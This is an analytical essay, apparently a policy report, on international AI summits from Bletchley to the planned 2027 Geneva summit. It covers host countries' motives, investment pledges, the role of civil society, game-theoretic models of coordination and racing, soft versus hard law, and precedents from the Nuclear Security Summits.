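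The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Swiss summit. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into the UN's September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue. The meeting itself still isn't a negotiation, but governments will probably treat the consultations as one because they have to agree on a text beforehand. They have only a few months to do so, and the first co-chairs noted that views still differ on the scope, priorities and institutional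 forms of AI governance.

### From the meeting to the ministry

For a practice to spread to another country, an official there has to learn of it, believe the reported results, find money and legal authority, and then adapt it to local conditions. Summits and online repositories mainly help with the beginning of this process. The UN's own work has the same imbalance. On the second day in Geneva, officials from three UN agencies presented a catalogue of AI projects across the UN system. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the session, they had counted 623 initiatives from 66 UN bodies, and only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body. They counted 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but only 152 items in training and outcome reporting. A ministry looking for something to copy therefore has many options,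 but much less help in learning to use them and little evidence on what worked elsewhere.

India offers a test, because a host should find it easiest to adopt what its own summit produced. It signed the voluntary principles on resilient and efficient AI, which favour systems that use less energy and water. The summit also brought huge investment pledges for Indian data centres. One of the Carnegie India essays cites projections that their capacity will grow from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030, and their annual water use from 150 billion to 358 billion litres. Many of the centres are in cities that are already short of water. In April 2026 India still had no binding sustainability requirements for data centres, and the essay urged the government to use the principles as an occasion to write some. Two months is too short to expect a new law, but the case shows how a government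 can endorse a good practice while its larger plans make that practice harder to follow.

The AI safety institute is the best candidate for a practice that spread from a summit. Singh and colleagues describe a "Bletchley effect" that led Britain, Singapore, the EU and the United States to set up such bodies. Of the four, only Singapore is a plausible case of copying, because the British and American institutes date from the time of the summit and the EU needed an AI Office anyway to apply its AI Act. Proving that Singapore copied would take evidence such as a minister's speech or a planning document that credits what its officials saw at Bletchley. Institutes founded after May 2024 are even harder to attribute to learning, because the Seoul Declaration had called for more of them.

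Egypt's case is better documented, although it didn't begin at an AI summit. The *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI* says that Egypt was the first Arab or African country to adhere to the OECD's AI principles and an early adopter of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The charter calls most such recommendations non-binding and "quite generic", and concludes that each country has to turn them into guidance its own officials can act on, which it attempts to do for Egypt. So a voluntary international text can shape national policy without a treaty. But Egypt had specific texts to work from, a formal way to join one of them, and people at home whose job was to adapt them. The New Delhi summit supplied the texts, but most of the rest is up to each government.

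No documented case has emerged of a government adopting a specific policy that its officials first learned about at an AI summit. Such cases may be rare, or they may be hard to see, since ministers like to present policies as their own and fewer than ten months have passed since the New Delhi summit. The people who maintain the two Commons could find out fairly easily by asking users what they did with an entry and publishing the answers. Without such a record, the claim that summits spread good practice remains plausible but largely untested.

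### Sharing in place of action

Aneja and Gupta doubt that the world needs more exchange. They argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many, if not all, of the harms discussed in Geneva and proposed remedies. The Dialogue has no enforcement authority, so the companies and governments responsible can attend without changing what they do. Aneja and Gupta also object to the assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself. A repository of successful applications rests on that assumption, and a ministry that reads it will find mostly reasons to buy an AI system.

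This can be true even if, as the Oxford group holds, harms in developing countries are under-documented. It is well known that facial recognition systems can misidentify people, but a government may not know how often the system used by its own police does so. The general knowledge is enough to justify a rule requiring tests, but the government needs local figures to decide how strict the rule should be. More discussion of the general problem adds little to either kind of knowledge.

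Defenders of exchange can reply that nobody gives up a binding agreement by attending a voluntary meeting, because no such agreement was on offer. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the New Delhi declaration for leaving out enforceable safety standards and ways of dealing with known harms such as bias and surveillance, but accepts that none of the summits was designed to produce binding standards. There is no documented case of a government dropping a planned rule because it had joined a platform instead. The more realistic danger is that a minister who has launched a repository considers the job done, and that officials spend months preparing for the next meeting instead of applying the advice from the last one.

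Aneja and Gupta propose, in part, a better kind of exchange. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need discussion from harms that are already well understood, and to set clear expectations of companies and governments on those harms, including enforceable limits. They also want it to give regulators and civil society practical tools, such as rules for public purchasing, requirements to disclose information about a model, and systems for reporting incidents. A government can write a disclosure clause into its own contracts without waiting for other governments, and they can then copy the wording. An AI company may not accept the clause, though. It has good reason to if the buyer is India, but if the buyer is a small country it might rather lose the sale, unless several of that country's neighbours insist on the same terms.

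## The view that summits mainly serve national and commercial aims

Sceptics think that large and small countries alike attend AI summits mainly for status, investment and access to powerful people. A small country that can't dictate terms to an AI company can still send a minister to meet the company's chief executive, ask for a research centre and talk to a dozen other governments in two days. Sceptics also think that officials write a declaration because a diplomatic meeting is supposed to end with one, and that few attendees would change their plans if the wording were different.

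If a summit makes AI safer, every country benefits, including those that did nothing to help, whereas the benefits of attracting a data centre go largely to the host. The host's ministers may also be able to open the data centre before the next election. A government with limited staff and money will therefore tend to put more of both into attracting the data centre than into negotiating the summit's text, even if nobody is being dishonest.

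However, American officials bargained over the wording of the Paris summit statement and then refused to sign it, which suggests that the text of such statements is not a complete afterthought.

### What the first three hosts gained

The frankest account of why a government hosts a summit is UVEK/EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of cabinet papers by the Swiss communications and foreign ministries, released under Switzerland's freedom-of-information law. Officials wrote the first paper in June 2025, when the cabinet was deciding whether to bid for a summit, and they looked closely at what earlier hosts had spent and how much attention they had received.

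Britain spent the equivalent of about 43 million Swiss francs on the Bletchley summit. In return it took the lead on AI safety before any other government had, and it used the summit to launch its AI safety institute. The institute was not purely a product of the summit, because it grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that Britain had set up earlier in 2023. But it needed models to test, and the companies that could supply them were at Bletchley. The institute has also outlasted the government of Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who convened the summit and lost office eight months later. In this case national ambition also benefited the public, because Britain could not credibly claim to lead on AI safety without doing some work on it.

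South Korea received much less attention for its summit in Seoul. The Swiss officials describe it as a more modest event and class it as a ministerial meeting, although leaders took part by video. Yet companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, which are among the most specific promises of the series. This counts against the view that the summits are all about display, because companies committed to the most at one of the least prominent summits.

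South Korea also had commercial reasons to be pleased, because two of its companies, Samsung and Naver, made the commitments alongside OpenAI and Google. It has stayed prominent in AI diplomacy since, and its UN ambassador will co-chair the next Global Dialogue. But its summits with the Netherlands on military AI began before the Seoul summit, so it might have become prominent without hosting it.

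Business became central at the Paris summit. The Swiss papers describe the summit as partly a showcase for France as an innovative technology hub, where the leading participants outbid one another with investment promises worth hundreds of billions. The evening before it opened, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. Part of this was foreign money for data centres, including a large project with Emirati backing.

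The event cost France about €13 million, not counting security. That is small next to the €109 billion in private investment, and the difference helps to explain why countries volunteer to host. But private investment isn't income for the French treasury, and investors had other reasons to choose France, such as its large supply of nuclear electricity. France's gain from the summit is the investment it would have missed without it, which is much harder to estimate than the total.

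The public-interest part of the Paris summit was far smaller. Current AI, the foundation that France launched with other governments, companies and philanthropists, started with about $400 million, less than half of one per cent of the French investment total. It funds resources such as open datasets, which researchers in other countries can also use. A purely national motive doesn't explain this well, though France got much of the credit.

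### India's $200 billion

India openly sought business from the New Delhi summit. Abhishek Singh, one of its lead organisers, gave three goals in an interview the week before for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. The first was for countries to discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation. The second was "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world", and the third was to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms.

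The summit went well as a business event. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology in India within two years. The two largest pledges came from Indian companies. Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio, promised $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group promised $100 billion by 2035.

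Those two pledges add up to $210 billion, close to the minister's figure, but they cover a longer period. If both groups spread their spending evenly, they will invest only about $50 billion in the first two years. The remaining $150 billion would have to come from other investors, or Reliance and Adani would have to spend much more of their money early. Either is possible, but anyone who remembers only the "$200 billion" figure will probably expect more investment in the next few years than will arrive.

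Some of the money was not new either. Microsoft said in New Delhi that it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the developing world by 2030, and that this built on $17.5 billion it had committed to India the year before. Someone adding up headlines could easily count the $17.5 billion twice and credit India with money that will go to Africa or Latin America. Anthropic announced a new office in Bengaluru, but it also said India had become its second-largest market, where a company would normally want an office even without a summit.

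The American investment firm Blackstone led a $600 million purchase of shares in Neysa, a young Indian company that rents out computing power for AI. This deal is much easier to check than a promise about 2035 because it has a named recipient and a fixed sum. But investors must have worked on it for some time before the summit, so the summit may have affected only when they announced it.

The deadline effect is less helpful here, because a fixed date also encourages companies to save good news for the summit, where an announcement beside a prime minister gets more coverage. The host then presents deals from the whole year as results of the summit week.

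The Reliance pledge shows how hard it is to find out what such a promise achieves. Reliance had told its shareholders in August 2025, six months before the summit, that work had begun on very large AI data centres at Jamnagar in western India, so even a data centre that opens on time would not show that the summit had caused it. If the company spent the $110 billion at an even pace, it would have spent about $12 billion by early December 2026. The summit assigned nobody to check that figure. The evidence will have to come from the company's accounts, where AI spending may be hard to separate from the energy, retail and telecoms group's other projects.

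India also gained strategically by joining Pax Silica on the sidelines of the summit. This American-led alliance, which already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, aims to secure the supply of computer chips among friendly countries and to counter Chinese AI. Nolan reads the move as a sign of warmer relations after a quarrel over India's purchases of Russian oil. It could be one of the most consequential results of the week. It is also a form of coordination, but among one group of countries against another, and India joined in the same week that it asked China to endorse a declaration on sharing the benefits of AI.

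The alliance complicates India's other ambition, to speak for developing countries. India was the first developing country to host a summit, and Alanoca and Okolo describe how it promoted "middle powers" as a third force beside the United States and China. Developing countries had a larger share of the programme than at earlier summits. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, planned with several partner organisations to use the summit to launch a research network on AI safety for countries that rarely have much say in it. But according to Nolan, participants who had hoped for a real coalition of middle powers were disappointed by the lack of concrete progress.

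### What Switzerland wants from Geneva

The Swiss cabinet papers list both national and international aims for the 2027 summit. Officials wanted to show that Switzerland is good at AI, to mediate between the great powers, to promote AI that respects international law, and to encourage Swiss companies and public offices to use more AI.

They also wanted to protect Geneva's position as a host of international organisations. The papers warn that UN headquarters was trying to move parts of digital policy, including AI governance, from Geneva to New York. Gulf states and some European countries were competing to host international organisations, and American policy was shrinking those already in Geneva. A summit would remind people that the city is a natural place for such work.

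Swiss officials stress different aims to different audiences. In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the communications minister, spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue on behalf of about forty countries and called for AI firmly anchored in human rights. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) adds that Switzerland wanted to emphasise the participation of developing countries at its own summit. Two days after the speech, Swissinfo published *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that in September Rösti told a business forum in Bern that the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects.

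The forum's organiser, the business association digitalswitzerland, wants to help Swiss companies "capitalise" on the summit. But in *Geneva as a stage*, an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), Ambassador Thomas Schneider listed a constructive contribution to international AI governance first among the goals. A minister addressing investors will naturally talk about investment, so no single speech is enough to establish what Switzerland wants. The cabinet papers are better evidence because officials wrote them for colleagues. They discuss mostly national benefits, but governance is clearly a serious aim too.

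Money has shaped the plan for Geneva at least as much as these aims. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) announced the cabinet's interest and its expectation that existing budgets, outside contributions and sponsors would cover the full cost. The ministries then planned for about 5 million francs. The communications ministry offered 2 million and the foreign ministry another 1.4 million in staff and services, which left a gap of roughly 2 million. The ministries could fill the gap from elsewhere in the federal administration or with outside money, but if they didn't, the summit would not take place in Switzerland. By the time of a follow-up paper, outside partners had promised 2.5 million, 1.75 million of it in writing.

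The current cost estimate is about 6 million francs, a seventh of what Britain spent. To keep the cost down, the ministries proposed inviting ministers instead of heads of state and government, whose security and protocol would have added several million. The ministries made this proposal even though they admitted that presidents and prime ministers attract more attention, which suggests that the country wasn't seeking only prestige.

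Sponsors must have a sufficient connection to Switzerland. The government has promised that they will have no say over the agenda, but even if it keeps that promise, a host that depends on companies for part of its budget has a reason not to plan an event they would dislike. However, the money comes from cantons, universities and foundations as well as companies, so no single sponsor should have much influence over the organisers.

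Swiss politicians have pressed for a more ambitious summit. In October, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported that members of parliament from every political group wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit. A few days later, *Switzerland Today* (Gloor, 2026) carried calls for more funding and for heads of state and technology chiefs to attend. In his column *Parldigi direkt*, Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament who supports the campaign, asks for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks and for testing that doesn't rely on the manufacturers. He writes that the cabinet hesitated at first but now backs the cross-party motion for more ambition and money.

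Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the Swiss cabinet rejected a motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues, although it shared some of their concern. They wanted Switzerland to use the summit to start an international process towards a legally binding agreement on severe AI risks.

Sceptics can point out that the cabinet accepted the motion that makes the event larger and refused the one that might have led to binding commitments. More charitably, the cabinet may have been limiting itself to what it could achieve. Schneider told the academy that a small country can't impose its ideas and that Switzerland would concentrate on subjects where broad agreement looks possible. The American government, which dislikes global oversight of AI, might well stay away from a summit if the host advertised it as the first step to a treaty.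 Both explanations fit the cabinet's decisions and lead to a cautious agenda.

### What the guests come for

The United States has used two summits to promote its own technology. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance promised that his government would do whatever it took to defend the American lead in AI. In New Delhi a year later, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight and offered countries what he called "sovereign AI capability". By this he meant that they should build their own systems on American technology. He said that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country and that "America wants to help".

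This could be a good deal for the buyer, which gets capable AI much sooner than if it tried to make its own chips and models. The seller also benefits greatly, because once a government has trained its staff on one company's system and moved its data there, changing supplier is slow and expensive. Hickok and colleagues warn that developing countries could end up "renting Big Tech's models" while politicians call this sovereignty.

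Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, told the same summit that every organisation running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch sells an alternative to the American systems, so he was also making a sales pitch. But a hospital that can't work without an AI service does have a problem if a foreign supplier, or that supplier's government, withdraws it.

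China's motives are harder to document. Two weeks before Bletchley, it published a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for a greater voice for developing countries and opposed exclusive blocs. At the summits, China can make that case to the countries it wants to persuade, many of which are also potential customers for Chinese technology. Taking part also gives China standing as one of the countries that write the rules, while the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though India had scheduled the summit over the Lunar New Year holiday, so it evidently saw some value in endorsing it. China holds its direct talks with the United States on AI outside the summits.

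Much of the attraction for small states is practical. The head of a large AI company is unlikely to visit thirty capitals in a year but may meet thirty ministers in a week at a summit. Switzerland is again the best-documented case. Rösti said at both Bletchley and Paris that his country wanted to host, and in New Delhi the Swiss president met Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and secured the 2027 summit. There was no formal procedure for choosing the host, so attendance and personal contacts mattered a lot.

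The connection with India has continued. Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026) describes an official pre-summit round table in Bengaluru, where Indian and Swiss officials, researchers and companies discussed data sharing, energy use in data centres and access to computing power. Switzerland has powerful computers and Apertus, an openly available language model, while India has a large technology workforce and long experience running digital services for huge numbers of people. So far the two sides have mostly identified subjects for cooperation, as is normal for a round table. If a joint project follows, it will be a benefit of the summit series that the summit declarations do not record.

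Small states may get less from the largest powers. Lucia Velasco asked in Transformer what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI development. A minister from such a country can get a meeting and a photograph, but would find it harder to get an American or Chinese official to talk frankly about the dangers of an unreleased model.

### Companies inside, civil society at the edge

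Many critics object more to the standing of companies at the summits than to their presence. At New Delhi, the heads of the big AI companies had their own round table on the same day as the leaders' plenary. Hickok and colleagues say the lasting image of the summit was Modi holding hands with a row of mostly American chief executives, all of them men. For much of the week, companies appeared to be the equals of governments, although they did not vote on the declaration.

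The organisers did not admit civil society groups, such as human rights organisations and consumer advocates, on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, made a similar complaint about the fourth day, which seems to be the day of Modi's speech. Alanoca and Okolo add that she said this on the summit's only all-women panel, which was the last session of the last day and held in a distant room.

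The dates kept other people away. Nelson pointed out that the summit coincided with the start of Ramadan and the Lunar New Year. Alanoca and Okolo also cite an Indian digital rights group that mapped the agenda and concluded that it left little room for questions about redistributing power or holding companies to account, despite the talk of democratising AI.

The critics' more serious complaint is that civil society had mostly not influenced the text before the leaders met behind closed doors. Separating heads of state from the public can be an ordinary security measure, and one day of it would matter little if civil society had already shaped the text. Hickok and colleagues found that organisations could speak at more and more events but had no clear way to affect the agenda or the outcome. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told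 Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with great urgency in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official result.

The organisers can fairly reply that New Delhi was the most open summit so far. It was the first that people could attend without an invitation. India accredited sessions by outside groups, put some of them on the main programme and set up expert groups before the summit. Hickok and colleagues themselves held an event there with over 400 participants. Bletchley had admitted few outside groups. Paris had given them places on a steering committee and in working groups but restricted access to the main summit.

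The organisers and the critics can both be right, because the organisers count who could take part, while the critics ask whose views changed the result. A published list of submissions, with a note of what the drafters did with each one, would make that influence much easier to judge. Companies have an advantage that has little to do with invitations, since no agreement on frontier AI will work unless the companies that build it cooperate. A human rights group can't offer to change a model, but it can check whether a company did what it promised, which nobody at the summits is currently responsible for doing.

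Civil society can take part earlier in Geneva, because the consultations before the summit are open to it. But the city is expensive, and many people from poorer countries will need visas. The cabinet papers also suggest leaving much of the surrounding programme to others, above all to AI for Good, the UN telecommunications agency's annual conference, which takes place in Geneva the same week. Alanoca and Okolo criticise this conference too, because almost half of its speakers the year before had come from technology companies. By saving money on its own programme, Switzerland may end up with one as commercial as New Delhi's.

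### Self-interest and coordination

None of this proves that the summits fail to coordinate. Governments also pursue their own interests in trade negotiations, and they still sign agreements. A host that wants prestige will work hard to get the United States, China and the big companies to come, and people who want an agreement can then use the opportunity. Without that motive, there might be no meeting at all. An unnamed governance expert told Transformer that if something went badly wrong with AI in 2029 and everybody agreed that governments had to act, they would be grateful that the series still existed.

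However, a host can often benefit from a summit without securing an agreement. Reliance and Adani would almost certainly not have withdrawn their pledges if the New Delhi declaration had been half as long. Britain, by contrast, had promised a summit on safety at Bletchley and would have looked foolish if the other governments had refused to say anything on the subject. A host's self-interest helps coordination most when the host can claim success only if the other participants agree to something.

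Even a host in Britain's position may settle for a weak text. A prime minister who needs an agreement before the summit ends will be tempted to drop whatever the most reluctant government objects to, and can still call the result historic. The pressure to finish is more likely to produce a signature than a change in behaviour. Commercial events also take up leaders' time, so a president who spends an hour announcing data centres has less time for the points that officials couldn't resolve.

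Switzerland has a somewhat better incentive than a country that mainly wants investment. It hopes that Geneva will remain a centre for digital policy for decades, which a two-day event won't achieve unless some of the work stays in the city afterwards. A small permanent office for the summit series, or a testing centre whose results other countries accept, would serve the Swiss interest and fill a gap that supporters of coordination have complained about for years. But either would need money every year, and the Swiss government has so far been reluctant to pay even for the two-day summit.

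## When sharing practice is enough and when binding agreement is needed

How much a permanent office in Geneva could achieve depends on why governments don't already cooperate. If they don't know which tests other governments use, a few well-informed staff could solve the problem. If each government knows what would make everyone safer but expects to lose out by doing it, the staff would also need a way to find out who had kept their word, and governments that hadn't would have to face consequences.

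Political scientists have argued about this difference since the 1980s. Many of them explained failures of cooperation with the prisoners' dilemma, a model in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does. Both therefore break it, and both end up worse off than if they had kept it. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued that his colleagues were wrong to treat this as the only problem of cooperation. He added the coordination game, in which each side mainly wants its choice to fit the other's. (The name is narrower than the everyday word, since two governments that keep a difficult promise to each other are coordinating too.)

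The two problems call for different institutions. Thompson and Snidal's *International organization* later summarised the argument that states in a prisoners' dilemma should set up monitoring and enforcement, while states in a coordination game need very little, because an agreement enforces itself.

Three invented examples show why. In each, two governments choose without seeing each other's choice, and the numbers stand for how much each government values the result.

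| Choice | Both choose the better option | Both choose the worse option | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models by method A or method B | 3 each (A) | 2 each (B) | 0 each |
| Hold back a risky system or race, when racing alone brings a small gain | 4 each (hold back) | 2 each (race) | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Hold back or race, when racing alone brings a large gain | 4 each (hold back) | 2 each (race) | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |

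### Agreeing on a test

Suppose both governments want to know whether AI models help people make biological weapons. Method A is somewhat better than method B, but using the same method matters more, because otherwise neither government can use the other's results. Once they have agreed on A, a government that switched to B would see its benefit drop from 3 to 0. It has no reason to cheat or lie about its plans, so a conversation between officials is enough. Even a fairly doubtful government should choose A if it sees at least a 40% chance that the other will.

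Guzman and Meyer argue in *International Soft Law* that governments can rely on non-binding texts when they are fairly sure they won't want to deviate later. They give the example of a non-binding memorandum through which 27 states use the same procedures for inspecting ships in port.

Governments may still disagree about which method to choose. If one country's institute invented method A and the other's invented method B, each country will push for its own. But both would rather accept the other's method than have no common test, and whichever they choose will last. Guzman and Meyer compare this to choosing a city for the Olympic Games. Several countries want to host, but the losers don't stage rival games once the committee has decided.

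### Holding back a risky system

Now suppose that each country has a developer with a powerful and possibly dangerous system. A government can make its developer hold back until the system is safer, or let it race ahead. If both hold back, each gets 4, while a government that races alone gets 3, so each prefers to hold back if the other does. But a government that holds back while the other races gets 0, so each has to consider how likely the other is to race.

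If *p* is the chance that the other government holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least two thirds. A government that is 60% confident the other will hold back would get 2.4 by holding back and 2.6 by racing, so it races. Two governments that both want caution can therefore end up in a race because neither trusts the other enough.

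Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Summits can help a lot here by raising trust, but promises are less credible than in the testing example. A government that secretly plans to race gets 3 if the other holds back and 2 if the other races, so it will also promise to hold back. A visible sacrifice, such as delaying a release or letting foreign experts examine a model, is more convincing than a speech.

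Shared science can also help. If a joint report persuades both governments that a hastily built system would endanger the country that built it, the payoff from racing alone might fall from 3 to 1. The confidence each government needs in the other would then fall from 67% to 40%, and it would fall further if the report also made a race between the two look worse. The report would make an agreement easier to keep even if neither government had promised anything.

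Adding participants has the opposite effect. Belfield expects the governance of frontier AI to concern between five and ten big companies. If one racer is enough to spoil the result for everyone, and the companies decide independently, then a company in a group of five needs to be about 90% confident that each of the other four won't race, and one in a group of ten needs to be about 96% confident in each of the other nine. This is a good argument for keeping some negotiations small and for not relying on trust alone.

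### When racing always pays

The last example changes only the payoff for racing alone, which is now 5, perhaps because the government expects a lasting military or economic lead. Racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. Even a government that is certain the other will keep its word gets 5 by racing and 4 by keeping its own. Both governments therefore race, and each gets 2. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and talking will not solve it while the payoffs stay the same.

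Inspections can lower the payoff from racing. Suppose a government that races has some chance of being caught and penalized. If the other government holds back, racing is worth 5 minus the chance of detection times the penalty. Once that product reaches 1, racing is no longer better than holding back. A 50% chance of detection with a penalty of 2 is enough, and so is a 10% chance with a penalty of 10.

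An expected penalty of 1 is the bare minimum, because at that level a government should hold back only if it is certain that the other will. If the penalty also applies when both race, the confidence a government needs that the other will hold back is 2 minus the expected penalty. At an expected penalty of 1.5 it needs to be 50% confident, and at 2 it should hold back whatever it believes about the other. Moderate checks therefore turn the prisoners' dilemma into a stag hunt, in which summits can help by building trust, even if inspectors don't catch every violation.

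Guzman and Meyer point out that most international agreements, including formal treaties, provide no sanctions for a breach. Retaliating also hurts the state that does it, so each injured state would prefer that another do it. Damage to a government's reputation is often not enough to stop it from cheating. Making a promise legally binding therefore strengthens the incentive to comply only a little unless somebody can detect a breach and is willing to respond.

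Belfield's plan for an international AI agency would both detect violations and penalise them. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Auditors could receive usage reports from large data centres and send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. Countries that refused to follow the agency's rules could not import the most advanced chips.

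Belfield, who made this argument in 2024, acknowledged that it would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if developers could spread a training run over many sites. AI researchers put much of their work into improving algorithms, so an inspector who only counts chips will probably miss more over time. Threatening to withhold advanced chips as a penalty also has less force against China, because the United States already restricts its access to them. Renewed access might have to serve as a reward instead.

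The prospect of losing future cooperation can deter cheating even without inspectors. Fearon (1998) recalls the argument, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, that rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can hold each other to an agreement. For instance, two countries may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's. Suppose the two governments in the racing example face their choice every year, and one betrayal leads to a race in all later years. A government that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in every year afterwards. It should keep its word if it values each year at least a third as much as the year before.

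That condition is easy to meet, but it assumes that the other government notices the cheating and can still respond. If a one-year lead in AI could become permanent, the cheated government would have no useful way to retaliate. People who expect such a lead therefore have reason to want checks in place before the race starts, instead of relying on punishment afterward.

### Soft law and hard law

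Lawyers call binding commitments hard law and looser ones soft law, but the difference is one of degree. Thompson and Snidal describe three features that can vary separately: whether the rules bind, how specific they are, and whether a third party is assigned to interpret or apply them. A non-binding text can therefore be more precise than a treaty, which may be so vague that nobody could break it.

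Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that governments choose soft law where it solves a problem better, not only when they fail to get a treaty. Soft agreements are easier to reach, restrict states less and leave room to change course when nobody knows how a situation will develop. These advantages matter for AI, where a rule about current models may be out of date before parliaments have ratified it.

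Strict rules can also drive away the states that most need to follow them. Thompson and Snidal note that harder law deters violations better but may discourage states from joining. A treaty with good inspections does little about a race between two countries if one of them stays out. Guzman and Meyer add that a government may accept more demanding promises if they aren't binding, so a non-binding agreement can sometimes change more than a binding one.

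States can also break promises without meaning to cheat. Thompson and Snidal describe the view, held by one school of thought, that states mostly comply with their agreements, and that when they don't, the usual reasons are unclear rules, oversights or a lack of capacity. A government that promised to test AI models but has nobody who can do it needs training and a method to copy, which a penalty would not provide. Exchanging good practice can therefore be useful even within a binding agreement.

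In the prisoners' dilemma, a purely voluntary promise is still not enough. A soft agreement can work only if it comes with checks on compliance and consequences that governments take seriously, and many governments that dislike treaties would dislike those too.

### Which problem AI poses

Test methods are the closest AI issue to a coordination game, because a shared method is useful mainly when others use it. But Abbott and Snidal, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, point out that some international standards address prisoners' dilemmas instead. Governments could easily agree on how to measure whether a model helps with biological weapons and still disagree about a rule against releasing models above a certain score. Such a rule would face a prisoners' dilemma, because a country that ignores it can gain customers from the countries that follow it.

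Incident reporting also has two parts, agreeing on a form and filling it in honestly. Governments would all benefit from a common form for describing an accident or a near miss, and would gain little from using a different one. Honest reporting is harder because everyone learns from a frank report, but the embarrassment falls on the country and company that made it. If the embarrassment is small, governments may report as long as they expect others to, as in a stag hunt. If it is large, each will want to read the others' reports and keep quiet about its own incidents. Confidential reporting could help by reducing the embarrassment, though it would also make it harder for outsiders to tell who was staying silent.

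The pace of development is the most disputed case. A government that thinks a rushed system could escape its developers' control will see little value in racing while others hold back, so at worst it faces a stag hunt. One that sees AI mainly as a source of power over its rivals will value that highly. The American vice president spoke as if he held the second view when he promised in Paris to do whatever it took to keep his country's lead. But a speech is poor evidence of what a government would do if offered a reliable agreement.

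The United States and China may see the problem differently. If one is in a stag hunt and the other in a prisoners' dilemma, the second will race, and the first will race too once it realises this. In that case, a summit that convinces one government of the dangers achieves very little until it convinces the other.

Scholars also disagree about whether it makes sense to sort issues this way. Fearon recounts that some political scientists considered cheating the central problem of international politics, while Stephen Krasner thought governments more often struggle to agree on which deal to make. Fearon rejects the choice, arguing that nearly every attempt at cooperation begins with bargaining over the terms and then runs into the problem of enforcing them. He also warns that governments' real preferences are often so hard to determine that most of the argument ends up being about which numbers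 belong in the payoff table.

Both criticisms apply to AI. Governments have to decide which systems count as risky before anyone can hold them back, and a country that is ahead may want to set the threshold differently from one that is catching up. The governments that hoped in Seoul to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit never got as far as enforcement. An inspection system would not have helped them, because they had no agreed thresholds to check systems against.

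Fearon concludes that governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time can more easily enforce an agreement, but also have more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will have to live with those terms for longer. The standing team and yearly summits that Velasco and colleagues propose could therefore make promises more reliable but delay the first agreement. That delay may be acceptable for a rule about inspections, but less so for a rule about models that will be obsolete in a year.

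### The Nuclear Security Summits

Governments have made voluntary summit pledges about a dangerous technology before. According to *Improving Nuclear Security* (2021), President Barack Obama called in Prague in April 2009 for an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. They wanted to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the essential ingredients of a nuclear bomb. The Arms Control Association's *From Sprint to Marathon* describes the international effort before the summits as underdeveloped, with rules that governments had agreed on but did not follow.

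Each Nuclear Security Summit produced a joint statement with voluntary and heavily qualified recommendations. Individual countries made more interesting promises. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, governments brought "house gifts", such as promises to send back weapons-usable material, train security staff or update a law, and reported at the next summit on what they had done. All 53 participating states made such a pledge at least once.

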